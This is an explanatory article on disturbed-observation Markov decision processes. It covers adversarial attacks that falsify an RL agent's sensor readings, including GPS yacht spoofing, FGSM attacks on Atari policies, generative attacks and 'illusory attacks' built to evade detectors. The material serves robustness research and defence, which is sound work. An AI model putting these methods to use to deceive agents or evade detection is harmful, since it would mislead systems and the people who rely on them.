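# Disturbed-Observation Markov Decision Processes: When an Adversary Changes What an Agent Perceives but Not the World It Acts In

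## What changes when only the agent's perception is disturbed?

A disturbed-observation Markov decision process (DOMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a ship's crew, that acts on a wrong reading of its situation. The agent chooses each action based on the state its instruments show, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers use it to work out how much damage sensor noise or deliberate deception can do, and which ways of acting work best despite it.

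In the summer of 2013, Todd Humphreys and a radio navigation team at the University of Texas at Austin led a 213-foot yacht off course without touching its controls. UT Aerospace's *Humphreys Research Group Successfully Spoofs an $80 million Yacht at Sea* (2013) describes how a custom-made device took over the ship's GPS receivers by sending false civil GPS signals, a technique known as spoofing. According to UT Austin's *spoofing a superyacht at sea* (2013), the navigation system then falsely showed the ship off course, and each time the crew steered to correct the error, they moved the ship slightly off its line. The electronic chart showed a straight track, while the ship's wake curved. After several such manoeuvres, the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one.

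The team altered only the reported position. The ship responded normally to its helm, and each of the crew's corrections would have been right if the reading had been true. The corrections were wrong because the crew based them on the reported position, while the ship moved from its actual one.

### The ordinary decision process

The undisturbed model is a Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that move. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

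A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. Policies here are memoryless, meaning that the action probabilities depend only on the current state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from the start, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

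Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect when it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect when it starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big].$$

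Averaging $Q_\pi$ over the actions that the policy might take gives back $V_\pi$, and that is the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the reward expected at the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This gives one equation per state, so a process with three states has three equations in three unknowns. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) solve them by starting with any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating until the values settle.

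On the right-hand side, the state $s$ is both what the agent observes when choosing an action, in $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the true state of the world, in $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and $R(s,a,s')$. An ordinary MDP uses the same $s$ for both, and most of its theory implicitly relies on this.

For the best achievable value $V^*$ a similar recursion holds, with a maximum over actions in place of the average over the policy:

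$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this from dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a problem from the solutions of its subproblems. An agent that takes a maximising action in every state is following an optimal policy. A finite MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. None of these results can be assumed to hold when an adversary alters the agent's observations.

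### Three states and two actions

This small example comes from an appendix to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the first paper to formalize the adversarial form of this problem. Three states, S1, S2 and S3, form a loop. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, and S3 leads back to S1. The discount factor is 0.99.

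| True state | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay | 0 | S1 |
| S1 | move | 1 | S2 |
| S2 | stay | 1 | S2 |
| S2 | move | 0 | S3 |
| S3 | stay | 1 | S3 |
| S3 | move | 0 | S1 |

(Anyone who looks up the appendix will find a different list of transitions. As printed, the paper's first action, which is "stay" here, takes the agent from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S2, and its second action leaves the agent in S2. This must be a slip, since the paper's own reward list pays the first action for going from S2 to S2 and from S3 to S3. The table above fits those rewards and reproduces the values that the paper gives.)

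The best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. It earns one unit at every step, so its value is 100 in all three states. The Bellman equation confirms this. In S1, moving gives $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, while staying gives $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. The wrong action in S2 or S3 is also worth 99. A single mistake therefore lowers the value by one unit out of a hundred if the agent acts correctly afterward, so a disturbance must keep causing mistakes to do serious harm in this example.

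### When the agent cannot see the state

Long before anyone worried about attacks, there was a model for agents that do not see the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes an MDP and adds a set of possible observations and an observation model $O(o \mid s)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. A single observation may fit several states, so the agent does better to use the whole history of what it has seen and done. It can pack that history into a belief, a probability for each state. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the standard update. After action $a$ and new observation $o$, the belief $b$ becomes

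$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts the agent's current state, and the factor in front reweights that prediction by how well each state explains the latest observation. (For a continuous state space, the sum becomes an integral.) The beliefs then serve as the states of a new, much larger MDP, which the usual methods can solve in principle, though often only with a great deal of computation. The agent also needs to know $O$, which describes how its sensors err, to do the reweighting.

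### The disturbed process

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, define a DOMDP as the tuple

$$(S, A, P, R, T, \gamma).$$

Five of the six entries are the same as in the MDP above. The new one is the disturbance kernel $T(\tilde{s} \mid s)$, the probability that the agent is shown state $\tilde{s}$ when the true state is $s$. The shown state always belongs to $S$, so the agent always receives a complete state that it can't rule out from that reading alone, even if it is the wrong one.

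One time step runs as follows.

1. The world is in the true state $s_t$.
2. The kernel draws a shown state $\tilde{s}_t$ from $T(\cdot \mid s_t)$. This uses the true state.
3. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t)$. This uses the shown state, and it is the only event in the step that does.
4. The world moves to $s_{t+1}$, drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. This uses the true state.
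5. The step pays $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. This, too, uses the true state, and the next step begins from $s_{t+1}$.

The false reading therefore affects the world only through the agent's action. If the policy gives the same action for $s_t$ and $\tilde{s}_t$, the error has no effect.

In the example, suppose the agent follows the policy that is optimal without disturbance, and it is shown S2 when the true state is S1. The policy chooses "stay" in S2, so the agent stays in S1 and receives no reward. If the readings are correct from then on, the loss is the one unit computed above. If the instrument keeps showing S2, the agent keeps staying in S1 without reward, because a memoryless policy chooses the same action for the same reading regardless of past results. Now suppose the agent is shown S3 when the true state is S2. This reading is also false, but the policy chooses "stay" in both states,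 so the agent receives its usual reward of one unit.

With finitely many states, $T$ is a square table with one row per true state, and each row adds up to 1. A sensor in the example that is right nine times in ten, and otherwise shows the next state on the loop, has the kernel

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The error rate is 10% in every row, but under the best policy the errors cause the wrong action one time in ten in S1 and S3 and never in S2. A table with ones down the diagonal describes a perfect sensor, which makes the DOMDP an ordinary MDP. A table with a single 1 in each row, on or off the diagonal, describes a deterministic disturbance. For a robot whose state is a vector of measurements, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of additive noise, $\tilde{s} = s + \xi$, where $T(\tilde{s} \mid s)$ is the probability that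 $\xi$ equals $\tilde{s} - s$.

It helps to compare this with disturbing some other part of the process. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, set noise on observations beside noise on actions. Say the agent chooses $a$ but its motors carry out $\tilde{a}$ with probability $\rho(\tilde{a} \mid a)$. The noise then disappears into a new transition kernel,

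$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{a}} \rho(\tilde{a} \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde{a}),$$

and the result is again an ordinary MDP, in which the agent still sees the state and can still plan from it. Noise on observations leaves the agent in a different position. The same shown state can stand for several true ones, the odds of what comes next depend on which of them is real, and earlier readings may help to tell. From where the agent sits, the Markov property has gone. Zhang and colleagues draw a further contrast with the older theory of robust MDPs. There the transition probabilities themselves may turn out as badly as possible, as when a robot proves heavier than its designers assumed, but the agent always knows the true state.

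Formally, a DOMDP is a POMDP whose observations are states, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe it as one. Their problem is distinctive because they assume that the learner has access to the true state during training but has no information about the noise kernel $T$ and no way to estimate it. The noise appears only when the finished policy is in use. This rules out the belief update, which needs the observation model, so the designer must instead look for a policy that loses little under disturbances that nobody has measured. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare this to much of control engineering, where designers build a controller for ideal conditions, knowing that noise, corrupted data or an attacker may appear later in some unknown form. They accept that POMDP methods are an alternative where the designer can estimate $T$, and they see the advantage of their own approach mainly where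 estimation fails, for instance because the noise changes over time.

The assumption suits a policy that learns in a simulator, where the program can read the true state exactly. It fits much less well when a robot learns on real hardware through the same faulty sensors it will use afterwards, and that problem may be harder. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents on three simulated movement tasks with noisy observations from the start, and even mild noise badly impaired learning on the two more difficult tasks. They interpreted this as confirming earlier work in which noise during training did far more harm than the same noise at deployment. Results about DOMDPs, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues define them, cover only disturbances at deployment.

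Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a POMDP can express the problem when the disturbance is hostile. Zhang and colleagues hold that it cannot, and Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. A POMDP has fixed observation probabilities, whereas an adversary can choose what to show based on the agent's policy. The two positions are compatible. For any one kernel $T$ fixed in advance, the process is a POMDP. If the kernel can change whenever the policy does, there is a family of POMDPs, and the agent has to account for the one that is worst for it.

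### From attacks on game players to a formal model

The problem began with experiments. Image classifiers were already known to fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, carefully computed changes that a person would not notice. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether such changes also fool a trained policy, and presented their study as the first to try this on a reinforcement-learning agent at test time. They trained neural networks on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms, then froze the networks and altered the screen images before they reached the policy. The game itself was not altered, so the experiment has the same structure as the five events above.

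Huang and colleagues computed the changes with the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, it works out whether brightening or darkening would count more against the action the policy currently prefers, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. Ordinary 8-bit images have 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the picture in that format erases a change of 0.001. When the limit instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best attack on a Pong player was to paint a fake ball below the real one. The attacks often worked, though less well, when Huang and colleagues had no access to the target network and computed the changes on another network they had trained for the same game.

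These attacks altered each frame separately to spoil the current action, without considering where the game would go next. The drops in score therefore show that the policies were fragile, but not how much damage an attack could do. Other attacks soon took time into account. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, also found that very small changes easily fool such policies, and Zhang and colleagues credit them with using the value function to guide the search for a harmful change. In the same year, Lin and colleagues attacked only some time steps and tried to lure the agent towards a state of the attacker's choosing. Defences lagged behind, and most adapted adversarial training from image classification, which means training on attacked examples. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, one such attempt by Behzadan and Munir raised the score under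 attack from −21 to −5.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that these borrowed defences lacked a theory of the problem. Their example was a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. They developed a theory using the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which adds an adversary to the MDP. At every step, the adversary chooses which state the agent sees from a limited set allowed for the true state. This let them define the worst disturbance by its effect on the total expected reward instead of on the next action.

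The DOMDP followed in 2022, when Jarne Ornia and colleagues replaced the adversary with a general kernel $T$, so that the model covers random noise as well as adversarial disturbances. They remarked that the SA-MDP is the special case in which $T$ puts all its probability on one shown state. This is true for any single adversary whose choices are fixed. But the six-element DOMDP tuple includes neither an adversary who chooses $T$ knowing the policy nor a limit on what that adversary could choose. To model a hostile disturbance, both must be specified separately.

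## How is the adversary described, and what may it do?

Zhang and colleagues supply the adversary and the limit that the DOMDP lacks. They write the SA-MDP as the tuple

$$(S, A, B, R, P, \gamma).$$

The SA-MDP has a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each true state $s$, where the DOMDP has a kernel. This set contains the states that the adversary may show the agent. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them, so $\nu(s) \in B(s)$, and it aims to minimise the agent's expected return. Zhang and colleagues intend $B(s)$ to contain states close to $s$, such as readings within a sensor's margin of error, which are inaccurate but still meaningful.

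In the three-state loop, suppose the adversary can report either the true state or the next one:

$$B(S1) = \{S1, S2\}, \quad B(S2) = \{S2, S3\}, \quad B(S3) = \{S3, S1\}.$$

With two permitted readings in each of three states, there are eight possible adversaries. Consider the one that always reports the next state, and an agent that follows the policy that is optimal without disturbance (move in S1, stay in S2 and S3). Starting in S1, the agent sees S2, stays, and never earns anything. Starting in S2, it sees S3, stays, and earns the full 100. Starting in S3, it sees S1, moves to S1 for no reward, and gets stuck there. If $B(S2)$ also contained S1, that one extra reading could let the adversary drive the agent out of S2, and the value of every starting state would be 0.

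### Why the adversary needs a limit

Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial if the adversary can show any state at any time. For example, the adversary could always show S2. A memoryless agent would then always draw its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid S2)$, so it would do no better than an agent without sensors. A designer could also build an agent that uses the same action probabilities in every state, and no false reading would affect it. Therefore, the best return that a memoryless agent can guarantee against an unlimited adversary, from a given starting distribution, is that of the best policy that ignores its readings.

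Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary is stationary, deterministic and Markovian, so that a given true state always produces the same false reading. This excludes an adversary that waits for a particular moment, one that randomises, and one that keeps its false readings consistent with earlier ones. It also excludes a budget for the whole episode, because the adversary would have to track how much it had already used, and the true state doesn't contain that information. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses such a budget, limiting the size of the entire sequence of perturbations $(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ instead of each one separately. With a Euclidean budget of 1 over 100 steps, the adversary can shift every reading by 0.1 or a single reading by 1.

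When the limit applies to each reading separately and the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the readings it can show. Such an MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so the adversary loses nothing by limiting itself to policies of that kind. If the agent has a memory, this argument no longer works, and Kaplowitz and colleagues show with small examples why the adversary may then want to change what it misreports.

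### A family of POMDPs with an opponent

Each adversary $\nu$ is a disturbance kernel with a single 1 in each row. The one that always reports the next state is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, let the adversary randomise too, provided that every reading it might show lies in $B(s)$. The allowed kernels are then

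$$\mathcal{T}_B = \{\, T : T(\tilde{s} \mid s) = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ \tilde{s} \notin B(s) \,\}.$$

The loop's sensor with a 10% error rate is in this family, although nobody chose its errors to do harm. So an SA-MDP is a family of DOMDPs, one for each kernel in $\mathcal{T}_B$, plus an opponent who picks whichever is worst for the agent's policy. For a given distribution of starting states, the designer wants to solve

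$$\max_\pi \ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}_B} \ J(\pi, T),$$

where $J(\pi,T)$ is the expected return when $\pi$ acts on readings drawn from $T$.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that fixing the adversary $\nu$ turns an SA-MDP into a POMDP. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this POMDP the DOMDP. Its observations are the states that $\nu$ might show, with probabilities $O(o \mid s) = \nu(o \mid s)$, and everything else stays the same. The agent's best policy in this POMDP is its best response to that adversary.

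An agent that knows it faces the always-next adversary can read S2 as S1, S3 as S2 and S1 as S3, and lose no reward. But if the adversary can respond to this new policy, it only has to start showing the true state. The agent in S1 then sees S1, takes it for S3, stays, and earns nothing. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so the problem is a game.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that any SA-MDP is strategically equivalent to a constrained zero-sum game with one-sided partial observability, meaning that only the adversary sees the true state. Their construction splits each time step in two. In the first half, the adversary chooses a reading from $B(s)$ while the agent can only pass. In the second half, the agent chooses an action while the adversary passes. Each half-step has a discount factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The reward comes in the second half and is divided by $\sqrt{\gamma}$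 to keep the total return the same.

### Interfering somewhere else

An adversary could also interfere with other parts of the process. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies four points in each time step where an attacker can interfere: the state, the observation, the action and the reward. In the older theory of robust MDPs, the adversary can interfere with the transition probabilities. In the table, a dagger marks whatever the adversary has substituted.

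| Target | What happens | What the adversary changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}), \quad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a)$ | The agent's belief about the state |
| Action | $s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a^\dagger)$ | The world |
| Transition | $s' \sim P^\dagger(\cdot \mid s, a)$ | The world |
| State | $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s^\dagger), \quad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s^\dagger, a)$ | The world, which the agent still sees correctly |
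| Reward | $r^\dagger$ replaces $R(s,a,s')$ | The payment |

The spoofed yacht was an example of the first row. If a tug had pushed it off its line, that would have been a state attack, and the GPS would have correctly reported the new position. A state attack resembles a transition attack, because the world's move followed by the attacker's push amounts to a new transition kernel. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that robust value iteration, a standard method, still converges to the optimal policy against worst-case transitions in problems small enough for the states and actions to fit in a table.

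*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) replaces the set of allowed action perturbations with a single number $\alpha$. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes control with probability $\alpha$, so actions come from the mixture $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi^\dagger$. Tessler and colleagues consider not having to specify a set a major advantage, but concede that their approach can't represent every worst-case perturbation. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) builds on the probabilistic version.

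An observation adversary can only get the agent to do what its policy already does somewhere in $B(s)$, whereas an action adversary who has taken control can impose an action that the policy would never choose. Ignoring all observations therefore protects an agent completely from false ones, but it doesn't help against an adversary who controls the agent's actions.

False rewards during training can lead the agent to learn a different policy. After training, the policy usually doesn't use rewards, so falsifying them at deployment changes only the total reward the agent receives, not its beliefs or actions.

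McMahan and colleagues found that if the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence for the victim is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They also found that if observation attacks are excluded, the best memoryless defence can be computed efficiently. Their attacker is more general than the one in an SA-MDP. For example, its goal may be to make the victim follow a particular policy, with a point earned each time the victim's action matches that policy.

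### How large should the set be?

Most experiments use a ball around the true state,

$$B(s) = \{\, \tilde{s} : \lVert \tilde{s} - s \rVert_p \le \epsilon \,\},$$

usually with the maximum norm, $p = \infty$, under which every coordinate can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at once. In four simulated movement tasks, the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues used radii between 0.05 and 0.15. These sound small, but the errors add up. The state of Ant, a four-legged robot, has 111 coordinates, so a radius of 0.15 allows a straight-line error of $0.15\sqrt{111}$, or about 1.6.

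The same radius can also allow much more harm in one coordinate than in another. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one coordinate at a time. Without errors, the average total reward was 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle barely changed it, to 3,584, while the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. At 0.2, height was the most harmful coordinate instead.

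Chen and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own radius, which changes with the state, and look for the largest set in which the worst adversary lowers the policy's return by no more than a chosen amount. The exact problem is intractable, so they solve an approximation. Their bound on how far the true loss can exceed the target contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The evidence that the method controls the loss therefore comes mainly from their experiments. The result is useful for finding where a given policy is fragile. It seems less suitable for describing what an attacker or a bad sensor will do, because the method assigns weaker adversaries to more fragile policies.

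A ball also has a hard edge, whereas much real noise, such as Gaussian noise, has none. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from a prior distribution $p(\tilde{s} \mid s)$ of the noise that the designer expects, and charge the adversary for departing from it. With one standard way of measuring the departure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the adversary's best choice is

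$$\nu(\tilde{s} \mid s) \ \propto \ p(\tilde{s} \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\lambda} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, Q_\pi(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price. Harmful readings become more likely than they were under the prior, but readings that the prior rules out stay impossible. Take the loop's 10% sensor as the prior. In S1, the true reading leads to an action worth 100 and the false one to an action worth 99. At $\lambda = 1$, the adversary raises the chance of the false reading from 10% to 23%, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ to 94%. If the prior is uniform over a ball, the adversary has to stay within that ball, so the usual hard limit is a special case.

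### May the adversary change what the state means?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, restrict the adversary by what a reading implies. In their intrinsic SA-MDP, it can only show states that call for the same best action as the true one:

$$B^*(s) = \{\, \tilde{s} \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\tilde{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \,\},$$

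where $Q^*$ is the action-value function of the optimal undisturbed policy. (A conference version in 2024 had introduced the idea as an assumption of consistency.) The motivation is that typical attacks on a game-playing network confuse the network without changing what a perfect player should do. Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one against the adversary.

Li and colleagues argue that the restriction excludes very little. They prove that $B^*$ and an ordinary ball of radius $\epsilon$ differ only near states where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps, and they estimate the volume of this region at roughly $\epsilon^d$ in a $d$-dimensional state space. That estimate fits isolated points, but where $Q^*$ is continuous, ties form a whole boundary between regions with different best actions, and the volume near a boundary is proportional to $\epsilon$.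 If a flat boundary divides a ten-dimensional unit cube and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the affected share is 2%, compared with $\epsilon^{10} = 10^{-20}$. In practice, an agent may be in affected states more than 2% of the time, since it can spend much of its time near such boundaries.

The restriction has a large effect in the three-state loop, which isn't continuous. It removes S2 from $B(S1)$ and S1 from $B(S3)$. Only two of the eight adversaries remain, and neither can reduce the optimal policy's return. The restriction would also have excluded the yacht attack, since a ship that is on course needs different steering from one that is off course.

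For agents that see images, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it alters the image's meaning. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies agents that plan with a world model, a network trained to predict how the environment will develop. It limits the adversary to small changes in each pixel, and distinguishes these superficial changes from the SA-MDP's changes to the state information itself. In practice, small pixel changes can also cause large errors about the state. In one of the attacks the paper describes, the altered image makes the network's internal summary resemble that of a different state, and the planner then plans from that summary.

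Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem with balls in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that attacks within a ball barely change what an image depicts, even when the ball is fairly large, and that recent defences succeed largely because of this. For example, when a car approaches a crossing, pixel noise of up to 15 brightness levels out of 255 makes the image look unnatural but leaves the pedestrians in place. An attack that uses a generative model can produce a realistic picture of an empty crossing. In their experiments, such attacks cut the agents' total reward by more than half and defeated every defence they tested.

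Sun and colleagues replace the radius by asking whether the shown state is realistic, meaning close to some state the environment can produce, and whether it could plausibly follow what the agent saw before. They say a reading changes the meaning if the nearest state the environment can produce is not the true one. Even moving a pedestrian by a centimetre would meet this definition. The criterion of Li and colleagues, a change in the best action, captures the danger better, but they use it to exclude exactly the readings that Sun and colleagues consider most dangerous. The appropriate limit depends on the threat. The intrinsic set suits faint noise on a camera image, but not an attacker who controls the whole video feed.

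### Staying undetected

An attacker may care less about the size of a change than about getting caught. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how far the adversary can alter the statistics of everything the agent sees and does. If $\rho$ is the probability distribution of the agent's observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack, the limit is

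$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the two distributions are identical, so no test on the agent's records can do better than guessing. In general, the adversary must remember what it has shown the agent, which violates the original assumption that the adversary is memoryless.

In a one-step example, the world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An adversary that always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's expected return from 1 to 0, but it also swaps the reported frequencies, which the agent could notice over many attempts. An undetectable adversary lies every time in the rarer state and half the time in the more common one. This keeps the reported frequencies at 1/3 and 2/3 and gives the agent an expected return of 1/6.

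Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a detector on four standard control tasks, with its false alarm rate set to 3%. It caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught illusory attacks. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the earlier attacks easily, but they were about as likely to find an illusory attack suspicious as an undisturbed run. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

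The always-next adversary in the three-state loop is undetectable in this sense, even though it has no memory. Suppose that the three starting states are equally likely and that the agent doesn't observe its rewards. Without an attack, the agent sees S1 followed by S2 forever, S2 forever, or S3 forever, each with probability 1/3. Under attack, starting in S3 produces the first of these sequences, starting in S1 the second, and starting in S2 the third. Each sequence is still equally likely, but the agent's average return falls from 100 to 33.3. The more powerful adversary that reports both S2 and S3 as S1 lowers the return to 0, but it can be detected because an agent that starts in S2 sees S1, moves, and sees S1 again, which can't happen in the undisturbed loop.

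## Is disturbing the policy the same as disturbing the process?

Researchers differ on whether to describe a false reading as changing the policy the agent in effect follows or the process it is in, with the other held fixed. The always-next adversary fits either description. Under its false readings, an agent that means to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3 actually stays in S1 and S2 and moves in S3. This behavior can be described as a bad policy for the loop or as a good policy in a loop whose states have the wrong names.

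To calculate how a given policy performs, a designer can treat the disturbance as a change to either the policy or the process, and apply ordinary MDP methods to whichever description is more convenient. This mostly doesn't work for finding a better policy, as an example with three states shows.

### The disturbed policy

When the true state is $s$, the agent sees $\tilde{s}$ with probability $T(\tilde{s} \mid s)$ and then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})$. Summing over everything it might see gives the disturbed policy:

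$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} T(\tilde{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}).$$

Jarne Ornia and colleagues write it as $\langle \pi, T \rangle$. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for a randomising adversary. If the adversary always shows $\nu(s)$, the sum has a single term, $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $\pi \circ \nu$.

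With finitely many states, a policy is a table with one row per state and one column per action, and the formula is a matrix product, $\pi_T = T\pi$. For the loop's best policy and the sensor that is wrong one time in ten, with "stay" in the first column and "move" in the second,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

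Each row of the result is a weighted average of rows of $\pi$. The first row is 90% the S1 row and 10% the S2 row, so it stays the same only if the policy has the same action probabilities in S1 and S2. The other two rows give the same condition for S2 and S3 and for S3 and S1. This sensor therefore leaves unchanged only the policies with the same action probabilities in every state. A sensor that confused only S2 with S3 would be much less of a problem, since the best policy chooses to stay in both states.

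Different disturbances can produce the same disturbed policy. Against the best policy, the adversary's eight deterministic strategies in the loop produce only four disturbed policies, because the agent stays in S2 whichever of the two readings it gets. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, base an attack method on this kind of reduction. In an Atari game, the reading is a whole image, but at most 18 action probabilities describe the victim's behaviour at any moment. An attacker can plan in terms of those probabilities and then work out the image.

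Sun, Zheng and colleagues also point out that the set of disturbed policies an adversary can produce depends on the victim. If the agent chooses "stay" or "move" with equal probability in every state, all eight adversary strategies leave its policy unchanged.

### Merging the disturbance into the policy

An agent that runs $\pi$ on shown states goes through the same true states, actions and rewards, with the same probabilities, as an agent that runs $\pi_T$ on true states in the undisturbed process. To prove this, let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states. The probability of a particular run of $n$ steps, readings included, is

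$$\mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} T(\tilde{s}_t \mid s_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid \tilde{s}_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Summing over all possible readings gives the probability of the true states and actions alone. The reading $\tilde{s}_t$ occurs only in the factors for time $t$, so the big sum splits into one small sum per step. Each small sum is $\sum_{\tilde{s}} T(\tilde{s} \mid s_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid \tilde{s})$, which is $\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)$ by definition. What remains is

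$$\mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of the same run for an agent that sees the true state and follows $\pi_T$. Rewards depend only on true states and actions, so they have the same distribution too.

Zhang and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, one can merge the two into a single policy and apply existing results about MDPs. They use this for expected returns, but the product formula covers the whole distribution of returns, including the chance of a disaster. For example, in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) train agents to keep the average return of their worst runs above a threshold, and the disturbed policy gives the right answer for that criterion too.

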